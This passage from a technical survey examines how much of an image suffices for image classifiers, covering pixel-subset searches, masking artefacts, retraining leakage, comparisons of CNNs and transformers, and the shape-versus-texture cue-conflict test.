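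The sizes of these sets are a poor way to compare networks, because some networks are more confident overall than others. After the researchers rescaled confidence to match accuracy more closely, the average set for VGG16, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, grew from 2.2% to 8.3% of the image, and only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence.

To measure accuracy, they instead kept a fixed share of each image's pixels, the last 5% to survive backward selection on CIFAR-10 (51 pixels) and the last 10% on ImageNet. They set the other pixels to zero. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks only on them. As a baseline, they used the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

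| Network and share of pixels kept | Original, full images | Original, selected pixels | Original, random pixels | Retrained, selected pixels | Retrained, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 5% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 10% | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
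| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 10% | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The original CIFAR-10 networks lost less than half a point on the selected pixels, and were slightly more confident than on full images. On ImageNet, Inception v3 lost about three points and ResNet-50 lost 31, although their accuracy on full images is almost the same. (Inception v3 takes larger images, so its 10% is about 8,900 pixels, against 5,000 for ResNet-50.)

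Pixel subsets selected for one network transferred poorly to others. One ResNet-18 scored 94.8% on the 5% subsets selected for it, but a second ResNet-18, trained separately, scored only 25.8% on them. A ResNet-20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%. Accuracy therefore fell about as much when the same architecture was retrained as when the architecture changed. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns can support accurate classification and that each network learns its own. Their ensemble results are consistent with this, since an average of several networks had larger sufficient subsets than its members, as expected if those subsets had to include patterns used by several networks. But the subsets may also have transferred poorly because the search found quirks in how one network responds to mostly blank images.

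Four people classified 100 of the CIFAR-10 images and scored 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Human accuracy on intact CIFAR-10 images is about 94%. Networks scored 92% to 95% with 5% of the pixels, but the search had chosen those pixels to suit them. Other networks are a fairer comparison, and they scored 26% to 29%, somewhat better than people. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the human test used only images that the networks had classified with high confidence.

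Carter and colleagues also found that, across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the pixels in Inception v3's sufficient sets clustered near the borders, which they take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. For one photograph of a pizza, the sufficient set followed the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it lay in the sky.

This goes beyond what sufficiency can show. The pizza may also have been sufficient, and the search may have removed it first. The position of the pixels also depended on the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20's pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge, but shifted towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. The gradient version of the search, which produced the ImageNet results, also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the exhaustive search had given different maps. Carter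 and colleagues answer that every set passed the confidence check, whichever algorithm found it. That makes the border pixels sufficient, but showing that the model relies on them would require removing them and measuring how much performance drops.

### Minimal images for people

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped a picture slightly or lowered its resolution and asked people what it showed, until every further reduction made recognition fail. The smallest picture that people could still recognise is a minimal recognisable image. Anyone who has seen the whole picture will recognise its fragments, so the experiment needs a constant supply of new viewers. The team enlisted thousands, according to the Weizmann Institute's news release *Less than Meets the Eye*.

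The recognition gap is the difference between the recognition rate for a minimal image and the rate for a slightly smaller version of it. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives Ullman's figures as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time. A tiny crop could turn an object that most people recognised into one that few did, while the models' recognition declined gradually. Ullman's group infers that human recognition has two stages. The Weizmann Institute's *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* describes a rough first pass that activates candidate classes and a second pass that checks each candidate by interpreting the details.

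The comparison has the same flaw as the human test on CIFAR-10, in the opposite direction. People's answers determined the crops, so every crop was at the limit of what people could recognise, but not necessarily at the models' limits. This guarantees some drop for people at the last step, though not one as large as 0.71. When Funke and colleagues made the conditions more equal for people and machines, the difference disappeared. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* also searches a collection of sketches for the smallest patches that CNNs themselves can classify. In a related test on the same sketches, letting a CNN combine information over areas larger than 47 by 47 pixels, about 4% to 5% of the image, made little difference to its accuracy.

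### What the network makes of a hole

Unlike a crop, a sufficient set of scattered pixels is not a continuous piece of a photograph, so the gaps have to be filled with something. The network was trained on photographs, not on images that are 95% blank, so its prediction may depend on the fill value or on the pattern of the gaps.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more squares, ResNet-50 more often predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". By the time 25% of the image was black, its predictions had little to do with the content. This happened even when they removed the least important squares first, so the loss of useful cues can't explain the effect, which they call missingness bias.

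The bias also changes which regions seem important. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which scores regions by masking different combinations of them, on ResNet-50 with eight different colours filling the masked regions. The top regions for two colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate three effects of masking an object: it removes the object's content, adds a new colour, and adds a new shape. For example, cutting a pair of sunglasses out of a photograph leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses, which still looks rather like sunglasses if the fill is black.

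To isolate the effect of shape, researchers masked objects along their outlines and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. They then measured it again after cutting each mask into quarters and moving the quarters to opposite corners, which removed the outline but kept the mask's area and colour the same. With black or grey fill, accuracy on some classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, fell much less when the mask kept the outline than with a method designed to hide it. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the network recognises sunglasses by the face around them, when it is recognising the shape of the mask. Masking can also make the surroundings seem less useful than they are. For example, ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse masked in black for a black grouse.

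Layer masking is designed to hide the mask's outline by tracking the mask through the whole CNN. Before each filter, it extends the visible part slightly into the gap by averaging neighbouring values, so that the filter doesn't detect an artificial edge. After the filter, it sets every position that received no visible input to zero and passes an updated mask to the next layer. The final average covers only the positions that are still visible.

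Averaged over all shares of hidden squares, ResNet-50's accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Squares hidden at random | Most important squares hidden first |
|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 18% | 34% |
| Grey fill | 24% | 37% |
| Layer masking | 58% | 48% |

Hiding random squares with black or grey fill did more harm than hiding the most important squares first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the crossword effect, since random squares are scattered while the important ones tend to be adjacent. With layer masking, hiding the important squares first did more harm, as expected.

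All this makes the results on original networks in Carter's experiment hard to interpret. Inception v3 scored under 1% on random pixels but 64.5% after retraining on such pixels, so the original network failed mostly because the input was unfamiliar, rather than because it lacked information. The original network could still classify images from the selected pixels, but the search had tried a huge number of masks and kept whatever raised confidence, which could include helpful patterns of gaps as well as helpful pixels. The earlier paper by Carter and colleagues reports that filling gaps with values sampled from other inputs changed predictions about as much as filling them with the mean. This gives some reassurance about using the mean, but it doesn't show that a particular set of pixels would stay sufficient with a different fill.

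### How far retraining answers the objection

New networks trained on masked images scored 92.5% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 65.7% to 71.4% on ImageNet. Their accuracy can't be due to unfamiliar input, because they were trained on such images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that generalise to new images. A new network could also use pixels selected by a different architecture, which they take as evidence that the patterns don't depend on the network used to find them.

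But the selection itself can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give an example in which the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. If an experimenter masks the object, a new network can learn to answer from the position of the gap. Their general result uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. For a masked image $x'$, mask $M$ and class $C$,

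$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixel values, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third would offset the second, but it is zero whenever the mask can be recovered from the masked image, which is easy when the masked pixels are filled with a constant value. The retrained classifier's accuracy then reflects both the pixel values and the mask.

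Rong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 only on masks that mark the pixels important to a network's answer, without the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. These masks differ from Carter's sufficient sets, but both methods use a trained network's response to an image to choose which pixels to keep.

Results from Carter and colleagues suggest that the selected pixels can pass one network's predictions on to another. A ResNet-20 scores 92.5% when trained and tested on full images, but it scored 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels selected by a ResNet-18. VGG16 also rose, from 93.7% to 94.9%, while ResNet-18 fell from 95.2% to 92.5% on pixels selected by ResNet-20. In each case the new network ended up close to the accuracy of the network that had selected the pixels, whatever its own accuracy on full images. The selection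 was based on the first network's predicted class for both training and test images, which could explain this pattern. The signal could be in the positions of the pixels or in their colours (a search for "ship" might keep the blue ones). Training a network on the masks alone, which record only the positions of the selected pixels, would show how much of the signal is in the positions.

Random pixels avoid this problem because a random mask has no relation to the class. Classifiers reach about 50% accuracy from a random 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, and 56% to 65% from a random 10% of an ImageNet image. Accuracy with selected pixels is about 40 points higher than with random ones on CIFAR-10 but only seven to ten points higher on ImageNet, and part of this advantage may be due to leakage. The ImageNet result is less surprising given that 10% of a 299 by 299 photograph is about as many pixels as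 a 95 by 95 thumbnail, and evenly spread pixels preserve the layout of the whole scene.

Retraining also shows only that a small share of the pixels in these photographs is enough to learn from, not that the original network relied on those pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi call the retrained network a surrogate. Carter and colleagues, whose own networks trained on selected CIFAR-10 pixels scored only 21% to 42% on full images, acknowledge that a retrained network may rely on other features.

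Researchers have tried to reduce the leakage by making the gaps harder to see. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses their procedure for the same reason. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that, even with this procedure, simple processing of an importance map that is unrelated to the network being explained can change the score.

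Some modern training recipes paste grey patches into the training images. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way was much more robust to grey squares than the standard version, although it still used the outline of the mask for classes such as sunglasses. Two models with the same architecture can therefore differ in a masking test because only one was trained on images with grey patches.

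A ViT needs no fill value for removed pixels, because it processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out. When Jain and colleagues left out large parts of images, a small ViT kept its original answer on most images, and when its answer changed, the new one was related. Retraining with missing patches hardly altered its behaviour, so the original network can be tested directly. The remaining patches keep their position information, so the network could in principle use the pattern of gaps. The method also can't remove anything smaller than a patch, so it can test whether regions are sufficient but not whether scattered pixels are.

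## Which image regions suffice for different architectures

In Carter's experiments, the scattered pixels that sufficed for one CNN were nearly useless to another, even one with the same architecture. Whole regions of a photograph are a better basis for comparing architectures, provided the same search is run on every network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran one search on 13 networks in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran a different search on 15 networks, most of them larger, in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. Both studies found large differences between kinds of network, but their results seem to conflict on ConvNeXt, a modern CNN that borrows design choices from transformers. ConvNeXt appears to combine many parts of an image in the earlier study, while about 5% of the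 image is enough for it in the later one.

### Sufficient patches in 13 networks

Jiang and colleagues divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, so that one patch is about 2% of the image. They looked for sets of patches that keep the network's confidence in its original class at 90% or more of its full-image value when everything else is blurred. A set $N$ of patches from image $I$ is a minimal sufficient explanation if it reaches that level and no smaller set inside it does:

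$$f_c(N) \ge 0.9\, f_c(I), \qquad \max_{n \subset N} f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(I)$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$. A grid of 49 patches has about 563 trillion combinations, so they used a beam search, which continues at each step from only the five most promising combinations. The search comes from structured attention graphs, a method Shitole and colleagues introduced in 2021. It usually finds several sets per photograph, and these can share patches, unlike Carter's sets.

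They then removed patches from each set one at a time, as long as confidence stayed above half its full-image value. They call the smaller combinations that pass this test sub-explanations. The number of sub-explanations shows whether a network's confidence falls gradually or suddenly as patches are removed.

The table gives averages over 5,000 ImageNet validation images for nine of the networks. Distilled networks are transformers trained partly to imitate a CNN's outputs.

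| Network | Type | Accuracy | Sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older CNN | 74.5% | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | Older CNN | 76.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-C2 | Same CNN, newer recipe | 80.0% | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Modern CNN | 82.1% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 81.2% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T | Transformer | 81.5% | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
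| DeiT-S | Transformer | 79.9% | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S distilled | Distilled transformer | 81.2% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | Distilled transformer | 81.6% | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it builds its confidence jointly from many patches, so that losing a few lowers that confidence only somewhat. Undistilled transformers are compositional. A disjunctive network needs only a few patches, but needs all of them, and can switch to another small set when one is hidden. Newer CNNs and distilled transformers are disjunctive. ConvNeXt-T has many small sets of patches, like the disjunctive networks, and thousands of sub-explanations, like the compositional ones.

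Either behaviour makes a network robust to hidden regions. The differences are averages, and Jiang and colleagues note that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular photograph. Newer CNNs and distilled transformers can classify up to 20% of the images from two patches, compared with about 10% for undistilled transformers.

### What the count of sub-explanations measures

ConvNeXt-T averages 5,360 smaller combinations of patches per image, but this average is a poor guide to a typical photograph. A set of six patches contains only 62 smaller combinations, so ten such sets have at most 620 between them, and even a set of eight contains only 254. Either a minority of photographs with very large sets supplies most of the total, or the count includes the same combination several times because patches can be removed in different orders.

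Like the sizes of Carter's sets, the count depends on a network's overall confidence. Suppose that in a task with two classes, the right class's score exceeds the other's by the number of visible useful patches minus four, and the full image has ten such patches. Multiplying every score by two or four would leave all the network's answers the same but considerably change the results of this search.

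| Scores multiplied by | Patches needed for 90% of full confidence | Sub-explanations per set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 63 |
| 2 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

The three versions combine patches in the same way and differ only in how confident they are. Measuring confidence relative to the full image, as Jiang and colleagues did, doesn't correct for this difference. Part of the gap between "compositional" and "disjunctive" networks may therefore be due to overall confidence. Rescaling confidence before the search, as Carter and colleagues did, would show how much.

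### Normalisation and distillation

To find out which design choice produces so many sub-explanations, Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with one change at a time. They first reduced the area each layer can combine, using 3 by 3 filters in ConvNeXt and smaller attention windows in the first two stages of Swin. They then changed the normalisation layers, which keep activations in a workable range, from layer normalisation to group or batch normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels (the outputs of different filters) together, while group normalisation rescales them in groups. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in older CNNs, rescales each channel separately.

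| Version | ConvNeXt-T: accuracy | ConvNeXt-T: sub-explanations | Swin-T: accuracy | Swin-T: sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 5,360 | 81.2% | 7,268 |
| Smaller areas, layer normalisation | 81.3% | 3,090 | 81.1% | 4,276 |
| Smaller areas, group normalisation | 82.0% | 7,477 | 81.1% | 7,039 |
| Smaller areas, batch normalisation | 80.8% | 673 | 80.6% | 943 |

Batch normalisation cut the number of sub-explanations by 78% in both designs, while accuracy fell by half a point. Jiang and colleagues had not expected normalisation to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention. In ConvNeXt, the average set stayed almost the same size (6.6 and 6.5 patches), so smaller sets can't have caused the drop in sub-explanations.

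They suggest that without rescaling across channels, a few very active channels can dominate the network's output. Measurements of the last block support this, since the strongest channels stood out much more with batch normalisation. But dominant channels could also produce larger scores, which reduce the count even if the network combines parts in the same way.

Changing how a model is trained can have a similar effect, even when its layers stay the same. Distillation from a CNN cut the number of sub-explanations for DeiT-S, which has layer normalisation, from 2,408 to 468. A newer training recipe raised ResNet-50's count from 6.8 sets per image to 11.0.

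Random seeds affect the number of sub-explanations much less than the training method does, though their effect isn't negligible. Over three seeds, DeiT-S averaged 3,731 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 1,257, so the model in the main comparison was at the low end. Distilled DeiT-S averaged 432, with a standard deviation of 65.

### Showing one network another's regions

Two networks can need the same number of patches but different ones. Jiang and colleagues investigated this with cross-testing, in which one network classifies a photograph from the regions that matter most to another. An algorithm called iGOS++ first maps how important each region is to network A on a 28 by 28 grid. Starting from a blurred photograph, they reveal the regions in order of importance to A and record network B's confidence in the class. The area under B's confidence curve is the insertion score,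 which they rescale so that 0 corresponds to B's average confidence on fully blurred images and 1 to its average on intact ones.

| Network tested | Map from VGG19 | Map from ConvNeXt-T | Map from Swin-T | Map from DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

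(A score can exceed 1 because a partly blurred photograph sometimes gives more confidence than the intact one.)

Every network does best on its own maps. VGG19's maps work fairly well for the other networks, but their maps work less well for VGG19. Jiang and colleagues infer that older CNNs use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. VGG19's high score on its own maps suggests it can handle partly blurred images in general, although iGOS++ had optimised those maps for it.

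Older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts, undistilled transformers and distilled transformers formed rough clusters when plotted by similarity of scores, with the distilled transformers closer to the CNNs. The ConvNeXt with batch normalisation fell in the ConvNeXt cluster. Its maps scored 0.74 on ResNet-50, only slightly more than the 0.72 for maps from the same network with layer normalisation. Changing the normalisation evidently affected how quickly confidence falls much more than which regions matter.

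The clusters are less distinct when compared with the variation between seeds. Swin-T networks scored 0.94 on their own maps, 0.87 on maps from copies trained with other seeds (standard deviation 0.05), and 0.82 on maps from VGG19. The gap between other seeds and VGG19 is only one standard deviation. DeiT-S has a larger gap, with 0.93 for other seeds and 0.79 to 0.85 for the networks in the table. Some of the difference in regions is due to architecture or training recipe, but how much depends on the network.

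Jiang and colleagues also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and ResNet-50-C2. The averaged predictions were 82.9% accurate, 0.8 percentage points better than the best of the three models. This gain would be expected if the models make partly different errors.

### ReX and the size of sufficient sets

Kelly and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's top prediction, whatever the confidence. They used ReX, an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*.

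1. It divides the photograph at random into four rectangles and tests the combinations of visible rectangles, setting the rest to zero.
2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility, which is one divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. A rectangle that suffices alone gets 1. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), each part of a smallest set of five gets 1/5.
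3. It subdivides the rectangles that have some responsibility and repeats the test, stopping when a piece contains fewer than ten pixels. If two rectangles only work together, it leaves one intact while subdividing the other.
4. It starts again from other random partitions, 20 in all, and averages the results to rank every pixel.
5. It restores pixels to an empty image in that order until the network gives its original answer.

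The resulting set is certain to be sufficient but only approximately minimal, because the last step does not remove pixels that turned out to be unnecessary.

The 15 networks came from five families, three from each. Kelly and colleagues ran ReX on 500 images from the ImageNet validation set and 500 from its test set. The sizes below are averages over the validation images, for which they had labels.

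| Network | Accuracy | Average set, all images | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | 89.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 88.0% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ViT Huge V1 | 88.2% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-152-B A2 | 84.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| Inception V4 | 84.0% | 23.0% | 22.4% | 26.1% |
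| Inception-ResNet V2 | 81.4% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% |

Networks with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of the image. ConvNeXt-V2 Large and ViT Huge V1 are 0.2 points apart in accuracy, but the regions that suffice for the ViT are almost twice as large. Inception V4, from an older family of CNNs, needs 23% of the image, while a ResNet-152 of the same accuracy needs 14%.

Architecture is only one possible cause of these differences, since the networks also differ in size, input resolution and pre-training data. Within the ViT family, the average ranges from 9.9% to 15.6%. Kelly and colleagues found significant differences within every family except Inception.

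Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sufficient sets may indicate overfitting in large networks, which they describe as myopic. The results don't establish this, because a network may rely on more than a sufficient set, and the networks with the smallest sets are among the most accurate on images they weren't trained on. Kelly and colleagues also offer another reading, in which small sets show that a network copes well with mostly blank images.

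After allowing for differences between networks, they estimate that sets are 2.6 percentage points larger for wrong answers than for right ones, with a standard error of 0.4. They propose checking set size after classification to flag possible errors. The gap is small for that purpose, and for EVA Giant and ViT Large it is just over one point.

### How much overlap to expect

To compare locations, Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate network from each family and the images that all five classified correctly. They measured the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ with the Dice coefficient:

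$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets of pixels and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 for ConvNeXt and ViT Large.

The observed Dice value of 0.14 between EVA's and Inception's sets is low but above chance. If EVA's set covers 5.4% of an image and Inception's covers 23%, placing both at random gives an average intersection of 1.2% of the image (0.054 × 0.23) and a Dice value of about 0.09. Because the sets differ in size, the value could only reach about 0.38 (2 × 0.054 / 0.284) even if EVA's set lay entirely inside Inception's. A value of 0.14 means that about 37% of EVA's set lies inside Inception's, compared with the 23% expected by chance.

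| Networks | Average set sizes | Dice by chance | Highest possible | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA and Inception | 5.4%, 23.0% | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ViT and Inception | 9.9%, 23.0% | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| ResNet and Inception | 14.4%, 23.0% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| EVA and ConvNeXt | 5.4%, 6.5% | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| ConvNeXt and ViT | 6.5%, 9.9% | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

The calculation is rough because it uses average set sizes, and sizes vary a great deal between images. It still shows that nearly equal Dice values can mean different things. The sets for ResNet and Inception overlap about as much as those for EVA and ConvNeXt, but the ResNet and Inception sets are so large that they would overlap considerably by chance.

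Random placement over the whole picture is also too low a baseline, since photographers tend to put objects near the middle. Two sets placed at random within the same 62% of the picture would match the overlap of 0.14 between EVA and Inception. To match the 0.29 between EVA and ConvNeXt, both sets would have to fall within the same 21% of the picture, which is less than the 36% that an average ImageNet object covers. The sets for EVA and ConvNeXt thus seem to share parts of the object, whereas those for EVA and Inception may have little in common beyond being near the middle. The same calculation groups ViT Large with EVA and ConvNeXt, although ConvNeXt is a CNN. The sets overlap more among networks with small sets, not within the CNNs or within the transformers.

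Two networks could rely on different cues even if their sufficient regions overlapped completely, because a region contains shape, texture and colour, and its position doesn't show which of these a network used. For one photograph labelled "home theater", EVA and a large ConvNeXt had very similar sets of sufficient regions, but EVA answered "home theater" and ConvNeXt answered "television".

### Several sufficient sets in one photograph

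Low overlap could also come from the search itself. Kelly and colleagues ran ReX with the same random seed throughout and report no repeat search on the same network with a different seed, so there is no figure for how much two such searches would overlap.

Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that the initial partition can strongly affect the ranking of pixels, so ReX averages over many partitions. In their example, a ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of a bus with a person in front of its middle. The map is crude after one partition, and further partitions produce two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 partitions, the peak at the rear tyre dominates. The ranking after 30 partitions yields two sufficient sets, one with the rear tyre alone and the other with the front tyre plus a sliver of the rear one.

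Kelly and colleagues compared only the top-ranked set for each network and image. If any of four separate regions of equal size suffices for a network, and the search returns one at random, two searches on that network would agree a quarter of the time. Their average Dice value would be 0.25, about what Kelly and colleagues found between different networks. ReX doesn't pick regions at random, but when two have nearly equal responsibility, small differences determine which ranks first. Cross-testing is less vulnerable to this problem because a region counts if it suffices for a network, even if that network's own search would have ranked another first.

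Like Carter and colleagues, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, searched images for separate sets of pixels that are each enough for a classifier to keep its top answer. Their algorithm divides the visible image into 16 pieces, replaces the least important piece with pixels from the average training image, and repeats this on what remains until removing any piece would change the top answer. For ResNet-101, it found three to six such sets in each of their pictures of Egyptian cats. These sets included an eye with facial stripes, one ear, and the stripes on the body.

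In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) applied the structured-attention-graph search to a photograph of a bee-eater and found three sufficient sets of regions for ResNet-50. They also matched the regions to labelled parts such as the head, wing and beak, so that sets can be compared across photographs. However, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports that ReX, which can search for multiple sufficient sets, found no image with more than one in the paper's medical collections.

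Photographs with more sets of sufficient regions are easier to classify. Kawano and colleagues grouped all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the number of such sets they found for ResNet-101.

| Separate sufficient sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 93.7% |

Among the pictures that the network labelled "pizza", those with more than five sets showed typical pizzas with tomato sauce, cheese and toppings. Those with only one set showed pizzas without sauce or toppings, or no pizza at all.

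The search also found more sufficient sets of regions for more accurate networks. Across networks from AlexNet to recent transformers, the rank correlation between accuracy and the average number of sets was 0.93. Kawano and colleagues suggest that networks generalise well partly because they have several independent grounds for an answer. The correlation can't establish this, because better networks might simply tolerate large greyed-out areas better, which would also let the search find more sets.

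Among networks of similar accuracy, the relationship looks much weaker. Nest-T and LeViT-256 differ by 0.1 points in accuracy, but Jiang and colleagues found 7.2 sets per image for Nest-T and 12.6 for LeViT-256. Across the 11 of their networks with accuracies between 79.8% and 82.1%, the rank correlation is only about 0.3. Their sets can overlap and must keep 90% of the confidence, so the counts aren't directly comparable with Kawano's.

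### Why ConvNeXt looks different in the two studies

ConvNeXt can combine many parts and still have a tiny sufficient set, because the two searches stop at different points. Jiang and colleagues stop when confidence would fall below 90% of its original value, while ReX only requires the class to stay in first place. With 1,000 classes, a class can rank first with very little confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a washbasin that ResNet-50 recognises with 60% confidence. On the sufficient set that ReX found, ResNet-50 still ranked "washbasin" first, but with 4% confidence.

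Averaged over three networks and three collections of photographs, the pixels ReX found sufficient to keep the label covered about 4% of an image. Kelly and Chockler also looked for sets of pixels that restore the original confidence and change the label when removed. These covered about 53% of the image.

If a network's confidence declines gradually as patches are removed, the right class can remain its top answer long after confidence has dropped below 90%. Jiang and colleagues found this gradual decline in ConvNeXt-T, so its sets under ReX should be tiny. Similarly, Swin-T had some of the largest sets in Jiang and colleagues' study, but Kelly and Chockler found that, like ResNet-50, it needed few pixels to keep its top answer.

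Kelly and colleagues object that a set can pass a confidence threshold without preserving the top answer. At the 90% level, this can happen only when the network's original confidence is below about 56%, because above that the set keeps more than half of the total probability and no other class can overtake it. The objection applies more widely to sub-explanations, which need only half of the original confidence. However, the ReX criterion accepts sets on which the network has little confidence in its answer. For a picture of a ladybug, adding at most 20 pixels of the same photograph to the sufficient set changed ResNet-50's answer to a young newt.

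The results also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Blur preserves an image's broad colours and layout, whereas ReX sets hidden pixels to zero. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their search with zeros instead of blur, the number of sub-explanations fell from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T and from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T thus went from having 18 times as many as ResNet-50 to about three times as many. Swin-T needed more patches than ResNet-50 with blur (8.0 against 7.3) but fewer with zeros (7.0 against 7.7).

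The searches also differ in resolution, since Jiang's can't select less than one patch, or 2% of the image, while ReX can select pieces of a few pixels. Jiang's study also used a small ConvNeXt, while Kelly's used much larger ones. Neither study ran both stopping rules on the same network with the same fill, so nobody has measured how much each difference contributes.

The method used to rank pixels can also create an apparent difference between architectures. When Kelly and Chockler replaced the ReX ranking with one from LIME, the average set of pixels needed to keep the label grew from 4% to 14% of the image. With a ranking from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activations, ResNet-50 needed about 5% of the image and Swin-T about 61%. ReX found small sufficient sets for both networks, so the Grad-CAM result doesn't show that Swin-T needs 12 times as much of the image as ResNet-50.

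## Shape against texture: the cue-conflict test

The cue-conflict test separates shape from texture, which a search for sufficient regions can't do. An experimenter makes an image with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and records which class the observer names. The result measures preference, which can differ from reliance. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that people nearly always named the shape, while four CNNs mostly named the texture. Later experimenters have moved a CNN's score by more than 40 points, some by changing its training and others by changing only the test images.

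### Making a cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, clock and truck. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture is a patch of skin or fur. A single bottle has no distinctive texture, so the texture pictures for that category show many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four CNNs classified correctly, because the test can't compare a network's reliance on texture and shape if the network doesn't recognise the texture.

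They combined the two kinds of picture by style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to repaint one picture in the manner of another. The computer adjusts the pixels of a new image until the CNN's activations come close to those for the object photograph, position by position. At the same time, it brings the new image's Gram matrix close to that of the texture picture. If $F_i(x)$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $x$, the Gram matrix is

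$$G_{ij} = \sum_x F_i(x)\,F_j(x)$$

The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions in the image. The sum discards where the filters respond, so the matrix describes texture but not layout.

The test has five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the shape and texture belong to the same category, so only 1,200 images contain a conflict.

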